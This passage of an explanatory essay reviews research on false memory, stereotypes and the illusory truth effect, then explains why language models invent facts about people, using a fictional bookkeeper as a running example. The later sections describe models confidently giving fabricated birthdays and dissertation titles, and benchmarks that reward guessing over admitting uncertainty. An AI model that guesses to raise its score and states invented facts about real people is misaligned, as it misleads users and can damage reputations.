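yes to a detail that was not in the story = (1 − *d*) × *g*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *d*. Suppose people read a story about Edmund Tarrowby that contains some details typical of an embezzler and some surprising ones, and suppose they answer like this:

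| | Typical details | Surprising details |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to details that were in the story | 80% | 70% |
| Yes to details that were not | 40% | 10% |
| Real memory (*d*) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Readiness to guess yes (*g*) | 0.67 | 0.25 |

People remember the surprising details better, but the typical ones score higher in the top row because people guess yes to them so readily. A researcher who looked only at that row would conclude that people remember typical details better. The calculation also shows why a false recognition rate is hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 50 percent could mean that people remembered nothing and guessed yes half the time (*d* = 0, *g* = 0.5), or that they remembered 40 percent of the time and otherwise guessed yes in five cases out of six.

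The made-up figures in the table follow a pattern that Stangor and McMillan found in a 1992 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. According to Gushue and Carter, people's recognition was more accurate overall for information that conflicted with their expectations, but their response bias favored information that fit those expectations. The size and direction of these effects could vary with the kind of experiment.

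How researchers handle guessing can reverse a study's conclusion. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) tested memory for texts about familiar routines and found that people recalled typical actions better than irrelevant ones. Graesser and colleagues (1980) found the opposite. Brewer and Nakamura attribute the conflict to how Graesser and colleagues corrected for guessing. They counted how often people "recalled" typical actions that were not in the text and subtracted this from the correct answers. Without the subtraction, their results agree well with the earlier ones.

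### The life of Betty K.

The same dispute arose over a study of expectations about a group. Snyder and Uranowitz (1978), in *Reconstructing the Past*, had people read a long account of the life of a woman named Betty K. Afterward they told some participants that she was now living as a lesbian and others that she was living with a man. A week later, participants answered multiple-choice questions about her earlier life, and their errors tended to fit what they had been told. Snyder and Uranowitz concluded that people had reconstructed her past to match their present beliefs.

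Bellezza and Bower repeated the experiment in *Person Stereotypes and Memory for People* (1981) and measured memory and guessing separately. They found that the label affected participants' guesses, but not how well participants could tell what had been in the story. Participants who couldn't remember whether Betty had dated boys in high school chose the answer that seemed likely for the kind of woman they now thought Betty was.

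This is a strong objection to the claim that stereotypes change memories. It probably applies to part of the Keller result as well, since people there also answered questions about sentences they were shown. But a participant who tells a friend that Betty never went out with boys is saying something false about her, whether it came from an altered memory or a guess. The difference matters more for prevention. Encouraging people to say "I don't know" can stop them from guessing, but not from reporting a false memory, because they think they do know.

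*Decision latencies to thematic and nonthematic distractors in prose* suggests that a theme can affect people even when they answer correctly. Students who had seen a unifying title for a metaphorical passage took longer to reject words that fit the theme but had not appeared in the passage. But each group had only ten students, and the effect appeared with only the easier of two passages.

### When people remember the surprising

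The newest experiments complicate Stangor and McMillan's result. In *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 138 students in all. Each student looked at 200 scenes and rated how expected or surprising an object was in each. For example, a lion statue is expected in a museum hall but surprising in a convenience store. Later the students saw the objects without their scenes, mixed with new ones, and said which they had seen before.

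Students recognized expected objects better than surprising ones. In the first experiment, they recognized 73 percent of the objects they had rated highly expected and 64 percent of those they had rated highly surprising. In an experiment with a delay of about a day, the figures were 55 and 49 percent. Guessing does not explain the difference. Students could answer "don't know," they mistook only about 6 percent of the new objects for ones they had seen, and guessing contributed 2 percent or less according to a model of their answers. Every new object also fit one of the scenes, so students could not identify the old objects by judging which ones belonged in a scene.

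Yacoby and colleagues think the expected objects had an advantage because people could use their knowledge to search their memory. A student who sees a loaf of bread thinks of a bakery, and then remembers the bakery scene. If she had seen the bread in a parking lot, thinking of bakeries would not help her remember that scene.

The pattern changed when the researchers asked the students whether they had found each object expected or surprising. The students did best with objects at both extremes and worst with those in the middle. The researchers suggest that people mentally tag very surprising and very ordinary events as such and can later recall the tag. They also review an experiment with cartoon strips, in which younger people better remembered that an ending had been unexpected, while older people better remembered that one had been expected.

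A surprising detail is most likely to be remembered when it plainly contradicts what a person believes, because she pays attention to it. Merely being irrelevant does not help. In an example from Brewer and Nakamura, readers of a story about a car race would pay little attention to a driver throwing away a candy wrapper, but a lot to a spectator who points at a car and turns it into a giant Twinkie. Memory for surprising details is also relatively good in tests given soon after reading and in tests that correct for guessing.

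Expected details have a greater advantage over unexpected ones as time passes and when people have to produce the answer themselves, because they can use general knowledge both to find a memory and to fill in a missing one. Both conditions apply to a person who talks about Tarrowby months after reading about him, with no list of sentences to check and no correction for her guesses.

### When the expectation is wrong

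People who added blindness to the passage about Keller drew on facts about her. Most people know no facts about a stranger, so they draw on what they believe about people like him. When Tarrowby's colleague remembers a disagreement about the accounts as missing money, she adds a detail as the Keller readers did, but hers is false.

Readers can infer unstated details from only a few lines of text. Owens, Bower and Black (1979) wrote a three-line introduction to a story about a woman who wonders whether she is pregnant and what to tell a professor. College students inferred that the professor was her lover and that the pregnancy was unwanted, though neither was in the text. The researchers note that the lines fit equally well with a happily married woman who has long hoped for a child and now has to cancel a television interview with a professor.

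People can even forget a plain statement about someone and remember something false instead. Gushue and Carter wrote a story about a man named Michael with 14 details stereotypical of Black people and 14 stereotypical of white people, and tried it out on white graduate students. All 11 who had read that Michael was Black remembered this a week later. Of the seven who had read that he was white, one remembered correctly, five remembered him as Black, and one did not answer. Seven people are too few to show why. The students may have found the Black stereotypes more striking, or they may have paid little attention to Michael's race when it was the same as their own.

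Accurate information that contradicts the stereotype may not be enough to fix this. *The effect of incongruent information on schematic processing in person memory* reports that when people heard one or two facts that clashed strongly with their picture of a person, they remembered the facts that supported it better than if they had heard no contrary facts, both right away and after a delay. If the effect holds for Tarrowby, a colleague who learns that he once returned a large overpayment may remember the disagreement about the accounts more clearly.

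## Repeated trivia statements and the illusory truth effect

If the person who told Tarrowby's colleague about the embezzlement tells her again a month later, having learned nothing new, then by Bayes' rule her odds should not change. But people tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants read 60 statements and rated how sure they were that each was true or false. The researchers chose plausible statements that few college students would know, on topics including politics, sports and the arts, and repeated some of them in later sessions. Ratings of the repeated statements rose significantly, whether the statements were true or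 false, while ratings of the others stayed the same. Later accounts usually report a rise from 4.2 in the first session to 4.7 in the third, on a seven-point scale. Because the researchers had decided which statements to repeat, repetition gave participants no evidence about whether a statement was true.

### How large the effect is

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies of whether repetition makes statements seem truer. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations when comparing a person's ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, and about 0.5 when comparing repeated statements with new ones in a single test.

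The newest pooled estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often means that researchers left disappointing results unpublished. After a correction for this, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher truth rating than a new one about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if repetition made no difference.

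Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people saw a statement more than once before the test, so their figure is for a single earlier exposure. Hearing a rumor every week might increase belief in it more. Their figure also comes mostly from trivia. The effect for news headlines was only 0.17, perhaps because headlines make readers more cautious or because researchers had not chosen headlines that readers would be unsure about. The story about Tarrowby is more like the trivia, since his colleague has no knowledge of her own with which to judge whether it is true.

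The effect also varies a lot from person to person, according to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, which describes a new collection of data from many such experiments. The effect is harder to isolate outside the laboratory. In Greenhill and Oppenheim's conflict-zone surveys, for example, causation between having heard a rumor and believing it could run in either direction.

### Why repetition makes a statement seem true

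The most common explanation is processing fluency. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people take the ease as a sign of truth, as they did when Reber and Schwarz printed statements in more readable ink. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants learned to associate ease with falsehood instead, which reversed the illusory truth effect. People may learn a similar association outside the laboratory. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that people also think a repeated statement is more likely to have been used as fake news on social media.

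Another explanation is familiarity. The colleague recognizes the embezzlement story, forgets that she has only heard it from one person, and assumes there must be some truth in it. Experiments in *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* support this explanation. Merely telling people they had seen a statement before, which doesn't make it easier to read, could affect how true they thought it was. The effect depended on whether they felt they recognized the statement.

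A newer account, the referential theory, explains the effect through coherence. A statement about Tarrowby and the accounts brings to mind what the hearer already knows about bookkeepers, money and theft. Each repetition strengthens the connections between these ideas, and the hearer judges a well-connected statement to be true.

Researchers can separate coherence from fluency by showing people a statement that resembles an earlier one but contradicts it. For example, someone who has read that Tarrowby resigned before the audit later reads that he resigned after it. Nearly all the words are familiar, so the second sentence should be easy to read, and fluency alone would make it seem truer. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports experiments in which people judged a statement less true after seeing a similar one that contradicted it. This is a problem for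 any account based only on ease of reading. The result fits the referential theory, although people may simply have remembered the first statement and noticed the conflict. Coherence can't be the whole explanation either, because ink color can affect judged truth without adding connections between ideas. The accounts are compatible, and probably more than one is right.

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, question whether the effect is a flaw. Their mathematical model shows that believing repeated statements more improves accuracy when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. This makes sense if the mistakes are random, since a careful person who occasionally misspeaks is unlikely to make the same slip twice. But it doesn't help when the teller repeats a single error, as in the embezzlement story, or when a chatbot gives the same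 false answer about a man several times, because the hearer's feeling that the claim is true doesn't distinguish new evidence from repetition.

### When people know the right answer

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" seem truer even when people knew enough to reject them. Psychologists had assumed that repetition matters only when people are unsure. Dechêne and colleagues had written that statements had to be ambiguous for repetition to have this effect, because otherwise people would judge them by what they knew.

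Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this could happen. In one, a person searches her memory first and relies on fluency only if she finds nothing. In the other, fluency comes first, and she uses her knowledge only if the statement doesn't feel easy or if she disregards that feeling. Let *k* be the probability that she finds the relevant knowledge, *f* the probability that fluency leads her to answer "true," and *g* the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The probability that she calls a false statement true is then:

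knowledge first: (1 − *k*) × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *g*]

fluency first: *f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *k*) × *g*

The models differ most for falsehoods that nearly everyone can spot. Suppose *k* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.5, and repetition raises *f* from 0.1 to 0.2:

| | "True" answers, new statement | "True" answers, repeated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 5.5% | 6% |
| Fluency first | 14.5% | 24% |

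The fluency-first model fit the 2015 results better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in the knowledge-first model. Different combinations of fluency and guessing gave the same predictions, so researchers could not estimate fluency and guessing separately. The model also assumed that people can use their knowledge as easily to reject a false statement as to confirm a true one. Rejecting is probably harder, since a false statement is a worse reminder of the relevant fact. With these problems fixed, the two models explained the 2015 results about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to tell the models apart, favored the knowledge-first model.

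So knowledge may protect people better than the 2015 study suggested, if they think of it in time. It does little to protect Tarrowby, because his colleague knows nothing relevant. She has only a general idea of the sort of thing bookkeepers do, and that supports the false story.

### Claims that almost nobody believes

Repetition might also help some claims more than others. In Pennycook, Cannon and Rand's *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), people who had already seen a false headline rated it as more accurate. According to a survey of the field, *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, one earlier exposure was enough, and the effect persisted even when the story was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. But repetition did not change how accurate people thought the statement "The Earth is a perfect square" was. Pennycook and colleagues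 concluded that the effect doesn't occur for extremely implausible claims, though a claim needs only a little plausibility to benefit.

A year later, two of the same researchers, Rand and Pennycook, joined Fazio in arguing that this limit might be an artifact of how researchers measure belief. A participant who must answer "true" or "false" can become slightly less sure that a statement is false and still answer "false." This is a floor effect, in which answers already at the bottom of the scale cannot show a difference.

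Suppose a large group of people hear both stories about Tarrowby. Each person has a private sense of how true a story is, from 0 to 100, and answers "true" if it is above 50. For the embezzlement, these private ratings are spread evenly from 30 to 70. For the sturgeon, they are spread evenly from 0 to 40. A second hearing adds 4 points for everyone:

| | Embezzlement | Sturgeon poaching |
|---|---|---|
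| Private ratings after one hearing | 30 to 70 | 0 to 40 |
| People who answer "true" | 50% | 0% |
| Private ratings after two hearings | 34 to 74 | 4 to 44 |
| People who answer "true" | 60% | 0% |

Repetition added 4 points to both stories, but a researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that it helped only the plausible one. A claim that everyone already calls true cannot gain either, because it is already at the top of the scale.

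Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested the effect of repetition on about 500 people, using 80 statements that ranged from absurd to obvious. Participants called 52 percent of repeated statements true, compared with 48 percent of new ones. If repetition adds the same amount of private belief to every statement, its effect on people's answers should be largest for statements that about half of people call true. The effect peaked for statements that 53 percent of people called true, with a margin of error that included 50. This fits an equal boost, but somewhat unequal boosts could have produced a similar result.

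*Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) tested directly for the hidden effect. It used 16 of the least plausible statements from that experiment, including "Elephants run faster than cheetahs." Each of 232 participants saw half of the statements five times while rating how interesting they were. Participants then judged all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true), which could detect much smaller changes than a choice between "true" and "false."

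New statements averaged −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21. The difference was statistically significant but only about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and people still firmly rejected both sets. The experiment used both more repetitions and a finer scale, so it can't show which one revealed the effect.

About 53 percent of participants rated the repeated statements higher, 19 percent showed no difference and 28 percent rated them lower. Those who showed no difference had an average rating of −49.7, near the floor of even the finer scale. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some of those who rated the repeated statements lower may have taken familiarity as a sign of falsehood. That is possible, but each person judged only eight repeated and eight new statements, so some would rate the repeated ones lower by chance. The researchers also report that the average drop in this group was significantly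 different from zero, but this adds little because they had selected the group for showing a drop.

The experiment shows that repetition can increase belief even in absurd claims. It included no plausible claims, so it can't show whether the boost is the same size for all claims. The 2025 results that favored the knowledge-first account don't rule out an equal boost either, because a floor effect could also keep people from answering "true" to blatant falsehoods.

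Equal boosts from repetition can still have unequal consequences for the person a rumor is about. In the table, one repetition persuades another tenth of the hearers that Tarrowby is an embezzler but persuades nobody that he is a poacher. If every hearing added another 4 points, nobody would believe the sturgeon poaching story until the fourth hearing. By then people would probably have stopped repeating it, since they prefer to share what they find plausible.

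Repetition can make people more willing to share a story, even one they don't believe. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* describes a study by Effron and Raj in which people saw headlines labeled as false up to four times. Repeated exposure made sharing the headlines seem less unethical, whether or not people believed them.

### Judging the claim at the first encounter

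The effect shrinks when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations when participants first did something unrelated, such as rating how interesting each statement was. It was 0.10 when they first rated each statement's truth, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports the same difference for news headlines. Participants who first rated headlines for interest later judged them more accurate than new ones, but those who first rated them for truthfulness did not.

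This protection appears to fade after about two days. It also applies only to the added belief that comes from repetition. If Tarrowby's colleague stops to judge the embezzlement story when she first hears it and decides that it sounds likely, she already believes it, even though a second hearing may not strengthen her belief.

General warnings that some statements are false do little. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.34 with a warning before the first exposure and 0.44 without one, and the difference was not significant once they took other features of the studies into account. Information that a particular statement is false, or comes from an unreliable source, works much better. With such information, the effect was −0.18, so people judged repeated statements slightly less true than new ones. The form may matter a good deal:

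| What participants learned about a false statement | Effect of repetition | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "disputed" | 0.04 | 5 |
| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| An unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| A correction after all the statements | −1.12 | 7 |

These groups are small and come from different kinds of experiments, so the order could change with more studies. Ye and colleagues also note that a "false" label has worked where a "disputed" label did not. Correcting a falsehood usually requires repeating it, and researchers once feared that this would strengthen belief in it. Ye and colleagues consider that fear less justified than it used to seem.

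### Accusations in the form of a question

Someone can also damage a person's reputation without stating anything false, by asking a question such as "Was Edmund Tarrowby Convicted of Embezzlement?" Daniel Wegner and three colleagues studied this kind of innuendo in *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), using newspaper headlines that either made a damaging claim about a political candidate or posed it as a question. The questions did less harm than the accusations, but they still left readers with a worse impression of the candidate, even when the headline came from a source that readers had little reason to trust.

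Distrust of a newspaper may protect readers less against a question than against an outright claim. They can decide that the claim is a lie, but it is harder to accuse a newspaper of lying when it has only asked something. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, explain the effect of leading questions by the ordinary rules of conversation. People normally have a reason for what they ask, so an observer who hears a leading question assumes the questioner has some evidence and treats the question itself as evidence. The answer can mislead as well, because people try to be cooperative. If someone asks Tarrowby how a bookkeeper might hide missing money, he may give a helpful and well-informed reply that makes him look guilty.

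Innuendo therefore works without repetition, and repetition may not strengthen it much. Ye and colleagues cite research in which repeating headlines written as questions did not reliably make them seem truer. But judging whether a claim is true is different from forming an impression of a person. A reader who has seen the question about Tarrowby five times might say she doesn't know whether he was convicted and still prefer that someone else keep the books.

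Evidence against an insinuation often fails to dispel it. In Nyhan and Reifler's *Displacing misinformation about events* (2015), people read about a politician who had resigned amid hints of wrongdoing. A different explanation for the resignation was more effective than strong evidence against the hints. Nyhan and Reifler think that people hold on to a discredited cause when they have no other. Proof that Tarrowby has no criminal record leaves his colleague wondering why he quit his last job, but learning that he left to look after his father gives her an explanation other than the missing money.

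## Why a model invents a birthday or a dissertation title

A language model can make a false statement about a person that nobody has made before, whereas people who pass on a rumor have usually heard it from someone. In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked popular models two questions about Kalai.

For the paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate," Adam Kalai and his coauthors asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07," "15-06" and "01-01." His birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of his doctoral dissertation.

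| | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |
| Correct answer | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

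All the wrong answers have a plausible form, since the dates are real calendar dates and the titles read like dissertation titles. Only the titles also have plausible content. They are about subjects people would expect Kalai to have studied, while nobody expects him to have been born on June 15 rather than June 16. An explanation of why models produce well-formed errors may not explain why an error would suit a particular person.

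### Predicting a tuna sandwich

The statistical explanation began with an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which gives the example of a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because people often write about tuna sandwiches. But if the same program writes a whole sentence of this kind, with a name, a restaurant and a day, the sentence will almost certainly be false. Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, rewards good prediction, and a model that predicts such sentences well will also make them up.

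A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements turn up in real text. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must make false statements about arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

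The 2025 paper extended the proof to cover questions and the answer "I don't know." *Nature* published a revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### From recognizing truths to writing them

The newer proof starts with an imaginary true-or-false quiz. Half of the items are true statements, which come up as often as they do in real text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the possible errors. A researcher can use any language model to answer the quiz by marking a statement "true" if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors.

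Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors, and the model assigns 100 of them a probability above the cutoff of 1 in 1,000. Together, those 100 errors make up more than 10 percent of what the model writes.

Suppose also that 10 percent of real, true text falls below the cutoff. If the model is calibrated, about 10 percent of its output does too. If there are far fewer true statements than errors, nearly all of that 10 percent is false, because each statement below the cutoff has such a small probability that the true ones add up to very little.

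This model gets 10 percent of the quiz wrong and writes falsehoods about 20 percent of the time. In general:

error rate ≥ 2 × quiz failure rate − (number of true statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration

Writing true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognizing them. A badly calibrated model could avoid the bound, but pretraining discourages bad calibration. If the model gave too much probability to everything above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

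### Facts that appear once

Models do well on quiz items that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but birthdays follow none. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and if the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model can't tell which date is right. It will do no better than a coin toss on the quiz items about that person, getting half of them wrong. The error rate for the answers a model generates is at least about twice its error rate on the quiz, so nearly every date it gives for that person will be wrong.

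The error rate then depends on how often a question concerns someone whose birthday is missing from the training text. Nobody can count the missing people directly, but the mathematician Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often they will come up. A birthday statement in the text would be new, given all the others, only if that person's birthday appears nowhere else. The share of statements that would be new is therefore the share that appear only once, and the next statement should be new about as often.

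Suppose a model's training text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 five times each. That makes 200 + 4,000 = 4,200 statements, and about 4.8 percent of them give a birthday that appears only once. If users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about the same share of their questions will concern someone whose birthday the model has never encountered. A model that always gives a date will get nearly all of these wrong. Dividing by the 1,000 people instead of the 4,200 statements would give 20 percent, which is too high.

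The model can be right about all 200 people, because the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* allows it to memorize every birthday in the training text, including those that appear once. The unavoidable errors concern other people, whose birthdays are missing from the text, and the 200 are used only to estimate how many of them there are.

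The example is also too small for the theorem to guarantee anything, because the theorem subtracts a margin for chance of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. For 4,200 statements the margin is about 1.3, more than the largest possible error rate. For 100 million it is about 0.015.

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that there is only one way to state each fact, and that the questions resemble the training text. If any of these assumptions fails, models would probably make more false statements. Real training text contains falsehoods that models repeat, and users may ask about obscure people more often than writers mention them. The theorem applies to models straight after pretraining, before developers refine them.

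The statistical argument explains the birthday much better than the dissertation title. Kalai and Vempala point out that publications usually appear many times, in their authors' résumés, on university websites and in indexes, so they see no statistical reason why a model has to invent them. They suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store every title. Kalai's dissertation is probably mentioned in several places online, so the wrong titles need an explanation other than a missing fact.

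### Why models don't just decline to answer

A model could avoid all of these errors by saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know." It never hallucinates, but it is terrible at predicting ordinary text. The theorem shows only that good predictors of text make errors, so it does not apply to this program or prove that all language models must make errors.

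Declining to answer makes a model less useful. *Nature*'s reviewers and readers would probably not want a chatbot that answers only what is in a small database. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate. For some mathematical questions, a system that never gives a false answer may have to leave a great many unanswered.

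Developers train models to decline to answer when appropriate, yet the errors persist. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten well-known tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth gave only partial credit. On a test that gives no credit for declining, a random guess at a birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical one that declines.

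In OpenAI's announcement of the research, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model the penalty in advance. To reward answering only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right, a test that gives 1 point for a right answer should subtract 3 for a wrong one. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right then gains 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70 percent chance, it loses 0.2 points on average, so it does better to decline and score 0. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*).

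For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the same SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. Over 4,326 questions, this reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but also the number of right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method, but it was more attractive under scoring that openly gave credit for declining.

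This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing, but weaker evidence that the tests are the main reason models still guess, because developers do not base their decisions on scores alone. OpenAI released GPT-5 thinking mini even though the older model had slightly higher accuracy. The incentive affects whether a model answers, but it explains little about which false answer the model gives.

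### When a common pattern displaces a rare fact

A model can get a fact wrong even when the training text contains it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an older kind of program that predicted each word from only the two words before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of," such a program uses only "out of," which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should come next. If sentences with "he" and "she" are equally common, the program will be wrong at least half the time.

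Modern models process the whole sentence, but an important word can still have too little influence on the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The words "AI scientists" had largely determined the answer despite the word "female", an effect the researchers call knowledge overshadowing.

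To test whether the imbalance causes the errors, they trained several models on made-up facts about events and where they happened. Each set contained a common pattern and a rare one that shared part of their wording. They then measured how often a model gave the common answer to a question about the rare case, compared with how often it gave that answer where it was correct:

| Common examples per rare example | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-410M |
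|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 59.4% | 33.6% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 42.6% |
| 100 | 74.4% | 60.0% |

The models often gave the common answer to the rare questions even though they had seen the right one in training, and they did so more as the imbalance grew. The statistical bound does not cover these errors because it concerns facts that are missing from the training data.

Seven months later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of random word pieces, so that they could control exactly how often each pattern appeared. The error rate rose with the logarithm of the imbalance:

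*R* = α × log(*P*/*P*c)

*R* is the relative error rate from the previous experiment, *P* is the number of common examples per rare one, and α and *P*c are constants that depend on the setting. By this formula, raising *P* from 2 to 20 increases *R* by as much as raising it from 10 to 100.

They found the same relationship with how much of the question the common and rare cases share, and with the size of the model. For example, only the word "singer" distinguishes "A famous singer in North Korea is" from many other questions about the country, and a model answered "Kim Jong Un." Common facts overshadowed rare ones more in larger models, which the researchers attribute to those models' greater ability to compress what they learn into general patterns.

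The formula can't hold indefinitely, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. In the 2024 experiments with random sequences, Llama-2-7B reached 100 percent at an imbalance of 100 to 1. The largest model in the 2025 study had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion. The result doesn't mean that larger models make more errors overall, because they also store more facts.

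The right answer is often still recoverable. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that hides a word such as "singer" and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If the predictions barely differ, the word is probably overshadowed, and the method boosts its contribution. This improved results by 27.9 percent on their own test of overshadowing, and by 13.1 and 18.3 percent on two existing tests. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) looks for the cause by tracing how the pathways for competing facts interact in the model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

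Overshadowing could produce the kind of falsehood that Edmund Tarrowby has reason to fear. Suppose one article in the training text reports that he left his job to look after his father, and thousands of others are about bookkeepers who left because money was missing. A model might then say that he left because money was missing. The experiments suggest this could happen but don't show that it does. What is frequent in text is also not always what people expect. Kim Jong Un's name is frequent in text about North Korea, for example, but few readers would find it plausible that he is a famous singer.

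### A familiar name

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different way that models come to invent facts about people. The company's researchers searched inside one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts.

Researchers chose the name Michael Batkin because the model had no information about such a person. When they had the model continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of," it wrote "pickleball." When they asked the chatbot what sport he plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him. Developers train chatbots to decline in such cases, and the researchers wanted to know how the training works.

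The researchers found a group of features that are active by default when a user asks a question and lead the model to say it can't answer. A name such as Michael Jordan activates other features, for familiar people and known answers, that suppress this default refusal. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess.

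The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks," a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had activated some of the familiar-name features, more weakly than Jordan's had but apparently enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers turned those features down substantially, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

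Because the researchers changed the features directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between features and answers. But the explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions.

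If the same mechanism operates in other models, the people most at risk of having facts invented about them are those with familiar names and poorly documented lives. A chatbot would decline to answer about a complete unknown and get the facts about a celebrity mostly right. Kalai is somewhere in between, because his name appears on many papers and may well activate familiar-name features in a model that has not retained the title of his dissertation. The researchers did not test this. Tarrowby would be fairly safe from invented facts as a private bookkeeper, but less safe if he became moderately well known for something else.

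The features for a familiar name affect whether the model answers, but the content of the answer has to come from whatever the model associates with the name and the question. For Karpathy, that was a famous paper in his field.

### A valid date and an expected crime

The statistical argument explains well why invented details have a plausible form. Spelling, date formats and the style of academic titles recur throughout the training text, so a model can reproduce them even when it has no information about the person.

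Experiments on older models suggest that models get better at inventing plausible facts as they grow. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list 25 manga (Japanese comics) by an invented artist, Haru Tanemura, and set similar tasks about other made-up names. Models with fewer than a billion parameters tended to repeat themselves, and about 15 percent of their answers were invented facts, compared with over 30 percent for larger models. Asking for 25 items encouraged the models to keep going, and these models had not been trained to decline. Still, a reader would notice repetition much sooner than a convincing list of comics that do not exist.

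Newer models can still give answers in the wrong form. When Kalai and colleagues asked what "PGGB" stands for, Claude replied "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund," which has no word beginning with B.

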